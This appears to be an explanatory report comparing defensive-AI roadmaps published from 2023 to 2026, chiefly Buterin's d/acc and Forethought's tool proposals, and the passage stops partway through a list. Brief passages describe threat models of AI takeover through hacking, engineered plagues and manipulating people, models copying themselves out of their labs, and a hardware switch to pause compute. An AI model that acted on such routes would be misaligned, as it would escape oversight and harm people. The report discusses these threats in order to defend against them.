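# Which defensive AI tools to build first: the published roadmaps compared, 2023 to 2026

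## What the roadmaps are and how an order can be read from them

Since 2023, technologists, research institutes, AI developers and funders have published lists of AI applications that might protect humanity from catastrophe. The applications range from forecasting systems and negotiation aids to pathogen monitoring and automatic software repair. This report uses "roadmap" loosely for any published text that lists defensive AI applications and gives reasons for preferring some to others. The writers broadly agree that market forces alone will not deliver the defences in a sensible order. They disagree about what to build first, but most never state an order, so readers have to infer it from other signs.

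### Why the order could matter

How much damage AI attack tools do can depend heavily on whether defensive tools arrive before them. Large programs contain undiscovered flaws, and an AI system that is good at finding them is useful to both thieves and maintainers. If the maintainers of a widely used program get a tool that finds and patches flaws a year before criminals get a comparable attack tool, they fix most of what the attack tool would have found, and the criminals have little left to exploit. If the criminals get their tool a year earlier instead, they break in and steal data, which the maintainers can't recover by patching the flaws later.

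A patch protects nobody until someone installs it, so the timing also has to allow for installation. Suppose the repair tool arrives at time R, maintainers need a further period D to run it and install the patches, and the attack tool arrives at time A. The defence is ready in time only if R + D comes before A. Defenders can gain by building the tool sooner, shortening D, or delaying A. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, gives an example of a long D in its August 2025 essay *Preparing for Launch*. It expects slow government procurement to hold up the automated rewriting of code in critical infrastructure, and thinks governments could start on that problem now. Hacking and patching draw on much the same capability, so a single new model may bring R and A forward together, in which case whether the defence is ready in time depends on D.

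In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that even a modest speed-up can be enough to get a defensive tool into use before the threat it addresses. They find it hard to imagine moving an important application forward by decades, and they think the most obviously profitable ones may move by only months or weeks. A tool's default arrival is the date it would be in use without any special effort. If an attack tool is coming in month 12 and the default arrival of the repair tool is month 15, a four-month speed-up puts the repair tool first.

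That argument holds only where the gap is smaller than the speed-up, and nobody knows the dates in advance. Hurrying can also waste money. IFP's example is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves as specified. Doing this for all critical infrastructure would have been prohibitively expensive in 2025, but better AI could suddenly make it affordable. In such cases, IFP would rather prepare to deploy quickly than build early.

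### The basic terms

Existential security is a state in which the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, is low and stays low. Surviving one engineered pandemic would not achieve this if another were just as likely. The term builds on "existential risk", which Nick Bostrom used in *Existential risks* (2002) for threats that could cause human extinction or destroy the potential of intelligent life originating on Earth.

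In the same paper Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. This is now usually called differential technology development. He thought it extremely difficult to enforce a watertight ban on a technology that has large commercial potential and needs neither rare materials nor big factories, and with self-replicating nanomachines a single breach could end humanity. But people have some influence over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over their order. His biological examples would fit into several of the current roadmaps. He wanted to speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons. He also wanted superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to come before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence would help with the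 dangers of nanotechnology and hardly the other way round. He granted that superintelligence had dangers of its own but thought humanity would have to face them eventually. Forethought now describes rapid progress in AI, the technology Bostrom wanted early, as the greatest driver of existential risk.

The idea stayed mostly within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and researchers at Oxford published a fuller account of it in 2022. It reached a wider audience through Vitalik Buterin, cofounder of the blockchain Ethereum, whose essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin named his programme d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.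 He presents it to effective altruists as a rebranding of differential technology development with more weight on liberal and democratic values.

Later authors kept only parts of the idea. Bostrom wanted to slow some technologies and speed up others. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) still includes slowing but concentrates on speeding up, which one group can do without first persuading everyone else. IFP objects that the original version considers only the risks of new technology and neglects what people lose when useful technology comes late. That objection helps explain why IFP's collection contains more science projects than security projects.

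Differential development assumes that people can tell protective technologies from harmful ones. The usual test is the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more in a given domain. Buterin concedes in *My techno-optimism* that the sorting will be imperfect and that one technology may play different roles over different time horizons. The balance also depends on how fast people can deploy a defence. IFP judges that defenders can put AI to work quickly in cybersecurity, whereas parts of biosecurity favour the attacker because vaccines and germ-killing ultraviolet light take longer to roll out than the worst pandemics take to spread. Many of the tools are dual-use, meaning people can use them both to protect and to harm.

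The tools fall into three groups, which Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt summarise in an abstract on Forethought's *Our research* page. Epistemic tools, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems, help people find out what is true and decide what to do. Coordination tools help groups reach, verify and keep agreements. One example would be an AI inspector that checks compliance with an arms treaty without leaking military secrets. Risk-targeted tools each address one particular danger, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or repairing software. Buterin groups the tools differently, but much of what he calls "info defense" consists of epistemic tools, such as prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

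### The documents

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) reviewed progress in the year since his essay and answered critics. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's paper followed two months later. Their employer, Forethought, is a small research group that began in mid-2024 and studies how the world might get through a rapid transition to superintelligent AI, according to its launch announcement, *Forethought*. The think tank IFP published most of *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of project proposals by outside experts, in August 2025 and asked the public for more in January 2026. Also in 2026, Wojciech Zaremba described the first priorities of the OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The foundation uses the term for society's capacity to withstand the risks of AI while using it. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, from the same year,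 proposed organisations and tools for others to set up.

| Date | Document | Kind of body | Main audience | What it lists | Stated order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Buterin, *My techno-optimism* | Individual technologist | Technology developers | Defences in four domains: physical, biological, cyber, information | No |
| Jan 2025 | Buterin, *d/acc* | Individual technologist | The same, and his critics in AI safety | The same domains, plus tools that help people thrive | No |
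| Mar 2025 | Forethought, *AI Tools for Existential Security* | Research group | People working on existential risk | Nine example applications in three groups | Not between the groups |
| Aug 2025, additions to May 2026 | IFP, *The Launch Sequence* | Think tank | US policymakers, funders and project founders | Ten science and seven security projects | No |
| Jan 2026 | IFP, request for proposals | Think tank | People with project ideas | Three aims: science, security, adapting institutions | No |
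| 2026 | Zaremba, *Resilience in the age of AI* | Grant-making foundation | General readers and possible partners | Four numbered areas | No |
| 2026 | Forethought, *Concrete projects* | Research group | Would-be founders | Eight projects, some of them AI tools | Yes, roughly |

The audience column is partly inferred from tone and content, since few of the roadmaps name their intended readers. Some items are not AI applications. For example, Buterin's list includes masks and air filters.

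### Stated and inferred orders

Of the seven documents, only Forethought's states an order, describing its eight projects as "ordered roughly by how excited we are about them". For the other six, a reader can at most infer an order from wording that gives some items priority without ranking them all, recommended staffing, money committed, or products released, and each of these can mislead.

A roadmap's wording is the most direct sign of its order, but even an explicit ranking needs care. Forethought adds in a note that some colleagues disagree about which projects belong on the list and in what order. It also picked projects that readers might not have thought much about, so a defence may be missing only because it is familiar. Weaker phrases are even easier to over-read. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin calls resilient physical infrastructure the "most underrated" defence of its kind. He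 is comparing its importance with the attention it gets, which leaves open whether it matters more than a vaccine. Zaremba numbers his four areas from bio-resilience to AI's impact on young people, but his stated reason for choosing them (large near-term risks and a chance of immediate impact) applies to all four and does not rank them. Forethought's March 2025 paper groups its tools by three steps: identifying the challenges, coordinating on a strategy, and carrying it out. These steps describe how people would use the tools, not the order in which to build them.

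Staffing figures are a weak guide to which tools should come first. Forethought suggests that around 30% of people in the existential-risk field should already be focusing on AI applications of this sort, and that the share could reasonably pass half once the applications are a big deal. These figures are recommendations, so they do not show where anyone works. They also compare the whole category with other work on existential risk, which does not help a reader choose between a forecasting system and a pathogen monitor. An organisation's own staffing can mislead too. Forethought was itself working on two of the eight projects on its 2026 list, the evaluation of AI character, listed first, and the governance of outer space, listed seventh. A reader who inferred the order from staffing alone would have put space governance near the top, although Forethought writes that it is much less confident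 of that project's present importance than of the others'.

Spending is better evidence of a funder's priorities than enthusiasm, but the published totals are often too coarse to rank anything. Zaremba reports that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but does not divide the sum among the four areas. The foundation's larger figure of $25 billion covers both AI resilience and a separate programme on life sciences and disease. Even a full breakdown would reflect prices as well as priorities, since protective equipment costs more than a forecasting website. It would also reflect what others already pay for. Zaremba notes that many large companies can spend heavily on their own cybersecurity, and the foundation plans to put significant resources into organisations that cannot. A small grant may therefore mean that the funder thinks a problem is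 minor or that someone else is already dealing with it.

Readers have to infer AI developers' priorities mostly from their products, but products are also the sign that other factors can most easily explain. AI progresses fastest where data is plentiful, a computer can quickly check an answer and deployment is easy, a pattern that IFP calls the "jagged frontier". Programming meets all three conditions. A company that releases a tool for repairing code long before anything for verifying treaties may have thought hard about priorities, or may simply have released what worked and had buyers.

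When the signs conflict, a roadmap's wording is better evidence of what its authors believe, while money and staffing are better evidence of what an organisation will do. An inferred order is still the reader's conclusion, and the authors might reject it.

### How far a proposal has come

A tool's progress has four stages. It is proposed when someone has published a description of it, and funded when someone has committed money to a particular team to make it. It is built when a working version exists, and in use when the people it is meant to help rely on it for real tasks.

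The first two stages are the hardest to tell apart because announcements blur the boundary between them. IFP pays authors $10,000 for each new proposal it publishes, but that money is for the writing, and the project stays at the proposed stage until a funder backs a team. Projects whose grants a foundation is still finalising have not quite reached the funded stage either. The "in use" stage covers very different scales, and a tool can reach it while still far from protecting a society. Zupass, an application that lets people prove they hold a ticket or membership without revealing who they are, had served hundreds of people at one gathering and thousands at a conference when Buterin cited it in *My techno-optimism*.

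None of the stages shows that a roadmap caused anything, and the tool often existed before the roadmap. Buterin's 2023 essay praised prediction markets and Community Notes, which attaches corrections to social media posts when users of differing political views approve them. Both were on his January 2025 list of the past year's progress. They had advanced, but the essay cannot have created them, because it described them as tools already in use. In the 2025 post he also makes a more modest claim that is easier to believe, that people who had worked on such technologies for years were becoming more aware of one another's work. Similarly, IFP noted in the footnotes to its proposals for defending software that Google's AI agent Big Sleep had already found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only malicious actors knew about and were close to exploiting.

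A tool that appears after a roadmap is hardly better evidence of the roadmap's influence, because somebody might have built it anyway. Forethought acknowledges that investment in an application may only displace work the market would have paid for, and that later automation may make the same work very easy to repeat. Better evidence would be a builder who names the roadmap as the reason for starting, or a grant to carry out a specific published proposal. IFP's process could produce such evidence, since it offers to introduce people whose proposals are selected to philanthropic funders and to help them find project leaders. Even then, it would be hard to tell how much sooner the tool arrived because of the grant, since a tool already in use looks the same whether the grant brought it forward by two weeks or two years.

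## Buterin's d/acc: defend every domain without central control

In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin fears that AI might kill everyone if it becomes superintelligent or, well short of that, let a handful of people rule a country without anyone else's cooperation. He points out that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and suspects that similar technology would let a 500-person elite, or even a five-person board, control a whole population. Dictators have so far needed people willing to carry out their orders, and robot armies would remove that check. Buterin thinks many plans for preventing extinction make the danger of minority rule worse, because they give a small group extreme and opaque power and rely on it to behave well. With d/acc, he looks for defences that don't depend on such a group.

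He also uses history to argue that defence supports freedom. Switzerland could leave so much power to its cantons partly because its mountains made it hard to invade, whereas the open Eurasian steppe produced the opposite kind of politics. He argues that technology can offer some of the same protection. If vaccines arrive quickly, governments have less reason to pursue people for spreading disease, and if computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. He cites only a few favourable cases, which help explain his values but are weak evidence for a link between defence and freedom.

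### The map of domains

Buterin divides defence between the world of atoms and the world of bits. He divides the world of atoms by scale, into large-scale physical defence and biology. He divides the world of bits into cyber defence and info defence, depending on how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence covers attacks where everyone agrees, such as the theft of cryptocurrency from a wallet, while info defence covers cases where people disagree, such as a misleading claim about a war. Info defence tools therefore have to draw on the judgement of a large group, whereas a security chip can work without anyone's judgement.

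| Domain | Technologies Buterin names | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | Missile defence, infrastructure that can do without long supply chains, satellite internet, self-sufficient living on Earth and other planets; in 2025 also solar power and batteries | Not mentioned |
| Biological | Germ-killing ultraviolet light, air filters and monitors, masks, cheap rapid tests, open-source vaccines, wastewater monitoring, early warning from public data | 2025: an assistant that steers its user towards venues with safe air |
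| Cyber | Security chips in phones, browser apps that cannot reach the rest of the computer, hardened operating systems, alternatives to passwords, blockchains, zero-knowledge proofs; in 2025 also formal verification | 2025: assistants that check proofs about privacy software |
| Information | Community Notes, prediction markets, scam warnings in cryptocurrency wallets | 2023: AI traders in prediction markets |

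Buterin's 2023 essay mostly lists defenses to have in place before AI becomes dangerous, and few of them use AI. Across the essay's four domains, he suggests only one use for it: AI traders could participate in prediction markets, most of which attract too few traders to be informative. Machine learning also looks like an obvious way to detect epidemics early from public data, but he doesn't discuss that use.

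Buterin's most concrete target is in biology. He wants the world to be able to detect a new pandemic automatically and make vaccines widely available within a month of its start. Local manufacturers would make the vaccines from open designs, and people could take them by nasal spray. He believes "a medium amount of funding" could achieve this, but gives no figure.

### How the ban on central control changes the choice of tools

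A d/acc tool has to protect people without handing power to a central authority, and some effective defences don't meet this requirement. Buterin's example is email, where the need to keep out spam has left a few large companies in charge of most email, and it is very hard to run a mail server at home. His 2025 post describes a more extreme hypothetical, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. This might well prevent terrorism, but everyone would be at the mercy of whoever ran the system.

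The same condition explains why he prefers Community Notes to an official fact-checker. Everyone would depend on an official body being both right and honest, even if it were faster and better informed. He blames centralised judgement for the World Health Organization failing for years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. Community Notes has no editor making the decisions. According to Blockworks' *Vitalik Buterin offers rosy views on Twitter’s Community Notes*, anyone can sign up to contribute, the program is open source, and Buterin sees a likeness to some cryptocurrency projects.

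For online identity, Buterin would rather websites keep out bots with zero-knowledge proofs than demand everyone's passport or block whole countries. This cryptographic method lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A visitor could prove that she is a unique citizen of some country without revealing which one she is. In biology, avoiding central control means favouring open vaccine designs and clean indoor air over mandates.

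Buterin calls central control a spectrum but doesn't say how much is too much, and some of his own examples are hard to place on it. Volunteers write Community Notes, but one company owns the platform on which the notes appear. He praises Starlink, a single company's satellite network, for keeping Ukraine online. He seems to accept a central operator when the service makes people less dependent on some other power, though he doesn't say so.

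Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, doubts that openness spreads power as widely as Buterin hopes. Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that anyone can in principle rewrite an open-source browser, but only a tiny fraction of people have the skill, and fewer still have the time. The toolmakers therefore keep most of the control. Nielsen also questions nine Twitter polls that Buterin offers as evidence of public feeling. In every poll, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by a decade to letting any single body monopolise it. But people who follow a founder of Ethereum tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so they are likely to dislike central solutions.

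### Survive and thrive, and three ways to lose

In January 2025 Buterin added an axis to his chart of the domains, running from "survive" to "thrive". He had noticed that tools for surviving attacks often resemble tools for living better. Community Notes helps hostile groups agree on facts, and a similar algorithm in pol.is, an online consultation tool, helps friendlier groups find points of agreement. Solar panels and batteries provide cheap clean energy and keep a town running when the grid fails. This overlap is useful because people will use and maintain tools that benefit them in normal times, so the tools will be available in a crisis.

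In the 2025 post, Buterin also makes his most direct argument for particular defences, based on three ways an AI might take over the world. It might hack our computers, which calls for cyber defence; create a "super-plague", which calls for biological defence; or persuade us to trust it or to distrust each other, which calls for info defence.

The argument takes up only a few lines, and Buterin doesn't show that his list of three defences is complete. It omits large-scale physical defence, which is odd because he names militaries in the same post as the actors most likely to be responsible for an AI catastrophe, and in 2023 he worried about robot armies crossing borders overnight. Taking those concerns as seriously as the list would mean adding a fourth defence.

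Since neither essay gives a build order, a reader can only infer a partial one from Buterin's domains and conditions:

- If AI takeover is the main worry, cyber, biological and info defence come before large-scale physical defence. If the worry is nuclear war, resilient infrastructure moves up, since Buterin expects most deaths in such a war to come from broken supply chains.
- Defences that work in the background come before defences that need obedience. In a scenario he sets in 2042, air filtering has already cut the spread of a new virus so far that it dies out even though only about 60% of people follow the basic advice on masks and staying home.
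- Tools that other tools depend on come early. Much biotechnology needs people to share their medical data, and many will do so only if they are confident about how it will be used, so privacy software has to come before that research.

These priorities can conflict with his condition about central control. For example, a company might be able to finish a proprietary vaccine platform in two years when an open one would take four. Buterin wants both speed and openness, and doesn't say which should take priority. He concedes that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, are proprietary, so the conflict is a practical one.

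### "We don't have time"

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community. Critics there argue that people can build all these defences if strong AI is half a century away, but not if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) is three years off and superintelligence three years after that. In that case, somebody also has to slow the dangerous technology down, which means regulation that may upset powerful people. Buterin accepts that in 2023 he offered only vague appeals on this point not to build risky forms of superintelligence. So he asks what regulation he would support if the risk is high and superintelligence may be only five years away.

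Buterin is wary of rules that fit only today's technology. SB-1047, a bill proposed in California in 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a state-of-the-art model for about $6 million. He also expects governments to exempt their own militaries from any safety rule.

Buterin's preferred measure is legal liability, which lets victims sue for damage done with AI. He would start with users, because they decide what a system does, and would extend liability to the companies that deploy and develop AI, because many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to do catastrophic harm, which would give every operator of computers or laboratories a financial reason to buy better defences. This is a clever way to link regulation to d/acc,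 but lawsuits come after the damage, and the threat of one does little to deter people who don't expect to face a court. Buterin says liability would not solve the problem of militaries.

If Buterin became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Manufacturers would put a security chip into industrial AI hardware that would let it run only if it received three signatures every week, one each from three major international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military. The signatures would not be specific to any device, so nobody could keep one country's machines running while switching off the rest. Consumer computers would be exempt. He thinks a year of "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

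Since the hardware needs all three signatures, any one body could stop it everywhere by withholding its own. That is a lot of central power for a programme meant to avoid it, though the body could only stop the hardware, and the stop would affect everyone equally. The scheme also covers only newly made hardware, so existing machines would keep running without the chip, and governments would have to agree on the scheme years before they needed it. If superintelligence is five years away, they would have to start almost at once.

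Buterin presents both measures as temporary. He guesses that laptops lag supercomputers by about five years, so restricting large machines can't work for long. The pause is meant to give people time to build defences, so his reply to the critics still depends on d/acc tools being ready when it ends.

### Dangers that leave no second attempt

Buterin's optimism rests partly on environmental history, in which one generation of technology caused problems and the next fixed them when people made the effort. The air over London is far cleaner than in 1952, and the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Critics answer that people had years to notice and respond to these problems as the damage built up, while a hostile superintelligence might leave nobody to build the next generation of technology. Buterin himself writes that such an AI "may well leave no survivors".

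He has also argued that attackers can have the advantage in one domain without disaster, because other domains can compensate. Cannons defeated castles, for example, without clearly making warfare easier for attackers overall. Critics don't see how this would work across his domains, since secure software doesn't protect against an engineered virus. They also worry that info defence may be the weak point, because manipulating a person is a fairly straightforward optimisation problem, while training an AI to protect someone from manipulation looks much harder. If domains can't compensate for each other, builders should start with the weakest one, which Buterin's map doesn't identify.

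Nielsen admires the essay but has a related worry that d/acc would not be enough if there are "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could threaten civilisation and that anyone could easily make once they knew how. He thinks humanity has survived its inventions because worse threats provoke stronger responses, and he reads d/acc as a way to strengthen that feedback loop. But he suspects the only sensible way to govern recipes for ruin is never to discover them. D/acc seems sensible to him if no such recipes exist, but if they do, he considers it a good start that does not address the main long-run problem.

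Nielsen also thinks sorting technologies into defensive and offensive will be harder than Buterin suggests. Many nuclear powers have described their weapons as defensive, and a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, which nobody would call a weapon. His other main complaint is that Buterin never explains how to make safety more profitable, although markets have historically undersupplied it. The liability rules of 2025 are a partial answer. Buterin's other answer is to find better ways to fund public goods, since he thinks tools without a central owner often have no business model. In his latest scheme, "deep funding", human jurors compare a small random sample of projects in pairs, and competing AI models fill in the rest. The models that best match the jurors determine the final valuation.

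### What has come of it

Besides Community Notes and prediction markets, Buterin's 2025 list of progress included open-source vaccines, recognition of the value of clean indoor air, zero-knowledge proofs in government identity systems, and open-source medical imaging. He gave no figures for most of this, and a claim like "growing recognition" would be hard to check. One of his more ambitious suggestions from 2023, a version of Community Notes covering the whole internet, is still only a design in Forethought's *Design Sketches*.

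Buterin's d/acc programme brought people together in autumn 2024, when Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, hosted "d/acc Discovery Day", with speakers on biological, physical, cyber and info defence and on neurotechnology. Buterin called it the first significant d/acc event. The name also spread. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours used its interview with him to point listeners to "def/acc", a programme for startup founders at Entrepreneur First.

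Buterin began making grants before his 2023 essay. In 2021, a windfall of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, paid for two organisations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. CryptoRelief responded to the Covid crisis and then turned to medical research in India. Balvi funds long-shot projects against Covid and other airborne diseases, including research on ultraviolet light, the vaccine groups RaDVaC and PopVax, and EPIWATCH, which searches public data for early signs of epidemics. Balvi requires its grantees to work in the open. Much of the essay's biological list consists of Balvi's projects, which suggests that in practice he started with biology.

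By October 2026 Buterin had also committed $40 million to secure hardware, biodefence and cybersecurity, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*. The Argentine outlet doesn't say how much goes to each. The list doesn't include info defence, so if the report is accurate, the money covers two of the three takeover routes he identifies.

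Buterin has become less enthusiastic about some tools. Early in 2026 he complained that prediction markets were shifting towards sports bets and short-term wagers on cryptocurrency prices, which provide society with little information, and urged them to help people insure against real risks, according to Particle.news' *Vitalik Buterin Warns Prediction Markets Are Sliding Into 'Corposlop'*. Around the same time he conceded that Ethereum had played "a very limited role in making people's lives better", as quoted in Blockworks' *Thursday links*. He left Ethereum off a short list of liberating technologies that included Starlink, Signal and Community Notes.

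Zero-knowledge proofs, one of the privacy tools, are in real use, if only at the scale of a conference. At Devcon in Mumbai in November 2026, which had some 5,000 participants, Indian visitors could claim a discount by proving that they held a valid Aadhaar, the national identity document, without showing it to the organisers (Virani, *Ethereum’s biggest gathering came to India for the first time*). Another privacy tool, fully homomorphic encryption, lets a computer work on data it cannot read, but it is doing less well. In 2025 Buterin named it as a way to make people comfortable sharing medical data. According to ETHTAO's transcript (2026), *以太坊的未来、安全与 AI*, he told a Hong Kong side event of the same Devcon that some group always has to hold the key that unlocks the results, and that it is very hard to build a group people can trust not to lose it. Such a group is the kind of central point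 that d/acc is meant to remove. Buterin also said that a science project he knew of had given up and drastically lowered its security standards.

By then, cyber defence had become more urgent for Buterin. In his Mumbai keynote he warned that AI was overturning old assumptions about security, such as the belief that software contains only a moderate number of undiscovered flaws (Faridi, *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Argues AI Is Undermining Crypto Security Assumptions*). He still expects defenders to win. In September he said he was betting about 90% of his net worth on AI favouring the defence in cryptocurrency security, according to iProUP. But in October he wanted the world to have as much time as possible to review old code and formally verify new code before the strongest attacks arrive, so he supported the Chinese developer Moonshot AI when it left advanced hacking skills out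 of the training data for its model Kimi 3.1. He considers limits on what a model can do much less harmful than limits on who may use it, which could make some people second- or third-class citizens because of their nationality or credentials.

Buterin may have changed his mind about slowing AI in general. Dobler (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin warnt* that he now considers this hopeless and fears that AI safety without an alternative model will end in domination by a few. If his doubts extend to the hardware switch, he has given up on the stronger half of his 2025 reply to the short-timelines objection. But he proposed the switch only as something to have ready, so he may still want it even if he doubts that anyone will use it.

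## Forethought and the case for tools that improve judgement and coordination

Buterin places prediction markets and Community Notes in one of his four domains, as defences against deception. In their March 2025 memo for Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that such tools have a wider use, because people who foresee new challenges and can strike bargains about them are more likely to handle them well, whatever the challenges turn out to be. They put these tools alongside defences against particular dangers. They set no condition like Buterin's against central control, but they warn that some coordination tools could help small cliques take and keep power.

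### Nine applications and the chain that links them

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give nine examples, three for each group of tools.

| Group | Application | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Forecasting | Warn of new technologies and their strategic effects; give rivals a forecast they both trust |
| Epistemic | Collective epistemics | Check facts and rate other AI systems for truthfulness |
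| Epistemic | Philosophy | Help people reflect on moral questions, or work on the questions directly |
| Coordination | Negotiation | Find deals among many parties, using private information without revealing it |
| Coordination | Treaty verification and enforcement | Check that parties comply, and perhaps enforce some terms |
| Coordination | Structured transparency | Reveal dangerous weapons work without general surveillance |
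| Risk-targeted | AI safety research | Automate the study of how to keep AI systems under control |
| Risk-targeted | Information security | Stop people stealing powerful models, and stop the models copying themselves out |
| Risk-targeted | Pathogen monitoring | Block the synthesis of dangerous viruses and detect outbreaks early |

Philosophy is included among the defences out of concern that humanity could make a catastrophic moral error without noticing, or that a superintelligent system could go badly wrong because its philosophical grounding was poor.

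The three steps behind the groups, from seeing a challenge to acting on it, build on each other. Suppose two companies are racing to build a system that neither knows how to control. With a forecasting tool they both trust, they might agree that they have about a year left. A negotiation tool might help them find terms for a slowdown that both prefer to racing, and a verification tool might let each check that the other is complying without learning its trade secrets. The companies would then need to use the extra time well, and automated safety research would let them do far more with it.

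Information security, a risk-targeted tool, in turn makes the agreement easier to reach, because the first two companies have less reason to slow down if a third can steal the model.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't rank the three groups, and the steps show only the order in which the tools would be used. If all the steps are necessary, a builder should work on whichever tool would otherwise arrive last, but the memo gives no dates for any of them. Some steps may not be necessary, since researchers can automate safety work without waiting for a treaty. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt guess only that the highest-priority applications fall within the three groups, and they allow that others could help indirectly. For example, AI that raises crop yields might make war less likely, which would also make a larger catastrophe less likely.

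### Four ways to speed a tool up

The memo's case for acting now is that a small speed-up can get a defence ready before the danger it addresses. This applies to safety research as well as to software repair, though safety research has no single date to beat. If AI systems begin to automate research on making AI more capable in January, but research on making it safe only in July, the systems get stronger for six months while human safety researchers try to keep up. Starting to automate safety research the previous December would instead put it a month ahead. Forethought thinks this automation could make an otherwise impossible deadline achievable with enough computing power.

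In the appendices, Forethought argues that the speed-up need not last, because a temporary lead is enough if it covers a critical period, and an early lead sometimes compounds. But it also notes that automating research in one area may help to automate it in another. Work to bring the December date forward could therefore bring the January date forward too, making the order harder to reverse in the case where reversing it would matter most.

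Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four ways to speed up the development of an application. The first is to supply data and tests. To train an assistant that stops people making big mistakes, someone could collect a dataset of mistakes people already identified. Tests help because a model can practise against them automatically, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing itself. This will be harder for judgement, because no rules determine whether two countries signed a good treaty in the way that the rules of Go determine who won.

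Another option is scaffolding, the software around a model that breaks a job into steps and checks the results. A tool for spotting misleading arguments might call a model several times for every sentence, with a different question each time. The next generation of models may make this scaffolding unnecessary, but the authors think it can still be worth building if the improvement comes at a crucial time, or if the better tool produces data for training its successors.

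The remaining routes involve less engineering. As AI systems take over research, progress on an application will depend more and more on how much computing power they can use for it, so Forethought proposes persuading company leaders and governments to reserve some for the most important uses, such as alignment research. It also proposes removing barriers to adoption. For example, a foreign ministry might refuse to use an excellent AI negotiator until it trusts the system with its secrets, in which case better privacy software would help more than a better negotiator.

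The right method depends on what is holding the application back and how soon people need it. Forethought prefers good datasets to scaffolding for a particular model, because datasets are more likely to stay useful when the technology changes. Deep learning, for instance, made earlier translation software obsolete. Forethought also favours work that machines will be slow to take over, such as experiments whose pace is set by biological processes.

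### Who should do the work

Forethought advises that about 30% of the existential-risk field do this work now, and possibly more than half later. It thinks this work often has more leverage than direct technical work because it can steer much larger quantities of machine labour. It also thinks many people would find it easier to contribute here than in politics, where everyone competes for influence over a few important levers.

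They don't derive either percentage from a calculation. The contrast with politics is also less clear than they suggest, because getting governments and company leaders to allocate computing power is political work, with few ways to influence their decisions.

Forethought also advises people who stay in their present jobs to find tasks that come up often and have clear inputs and outputs, and to keep examples of good work that could later train an AI system. It tells them to expect some methods to become practical only when AI can do large amounts of thinking at low cost. For example, a contact-tracing app could use detailed personal information to give each user tailored infection advice, which no health service has the staff to do by hand.

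### The earlier case for better judgement

Lukas Finnveden had already made the case for the epistemic group in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). "Epistemics" here means how people and institutions form their beliefs. Finnveden thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from unforced errors. Hardly any powerful people want AI to take over, but he thinks many of them underestimate the chance that it will. He would more than halve his estimate of the probability of a takeover if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk.

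That would be a huge reduction, but it is one person's judgement about a world where people have much more accurate beliefs than they do now, and no forecasting tool could produce that world alone. Even people who see the danger clearly may keep racing because they expect their rivals to, so Finnveden's argument also supports building coordination tools.

Finnveden also needs a reason to start early, because AI will get better at research and forecasting anyway. He suggests that a society's habits of judgement can become entrenched, because people with poor methods can't easily tell which methods would be better. People may also be more willing to support a truth-seeking method before they know what it will conclude. For example, a political party might welcome a neutral AI adviser while it expects the adviser to support its policies, but resist it after the first unwelcome report. Finnveden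 considers these arguments plausible but less solid than his argument that epistemics matters.

He would like AI to improve faster at understanding the world (forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy) than at building new technologies, because he fears those technologies could cause accidents or be misused. The plan works only if people can speed up one kind of ability without the other, and he gives some reasons to think they can. Engineers usually get quicker and clearer feedback than strategists, and they can more often divide a problem into separate parts. Political bias is also a bigger problem for someone judging a policy than for someone designing a robot. He admits that all of these differences have exceptions.

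Finnveden looks for projects that more computing power won't make redundant and that industry isn't already pursuing. He suggests experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth when they can't easily check the answer. He also suggests using AI to write many forecasting questions and later settle them, which would give forecasting systems plenty of practice. He particularly wants to impress frontier AI companies and governments early, because they will have the best access to the strongest models and because he cares most that their decisions are well informed.

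### Which change comes first

In December 2025 Forethought asked which of AI's large effects might arrive first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three possible paths, each of which favours different preparations:

- **Silent intelligence explosion.** AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid improvement, so the world faces superintelligence with roughly its present institutions. Preparing to automate safety research seems especially important on this path, and preparing for a coordinated slowdown may be worth a shot.
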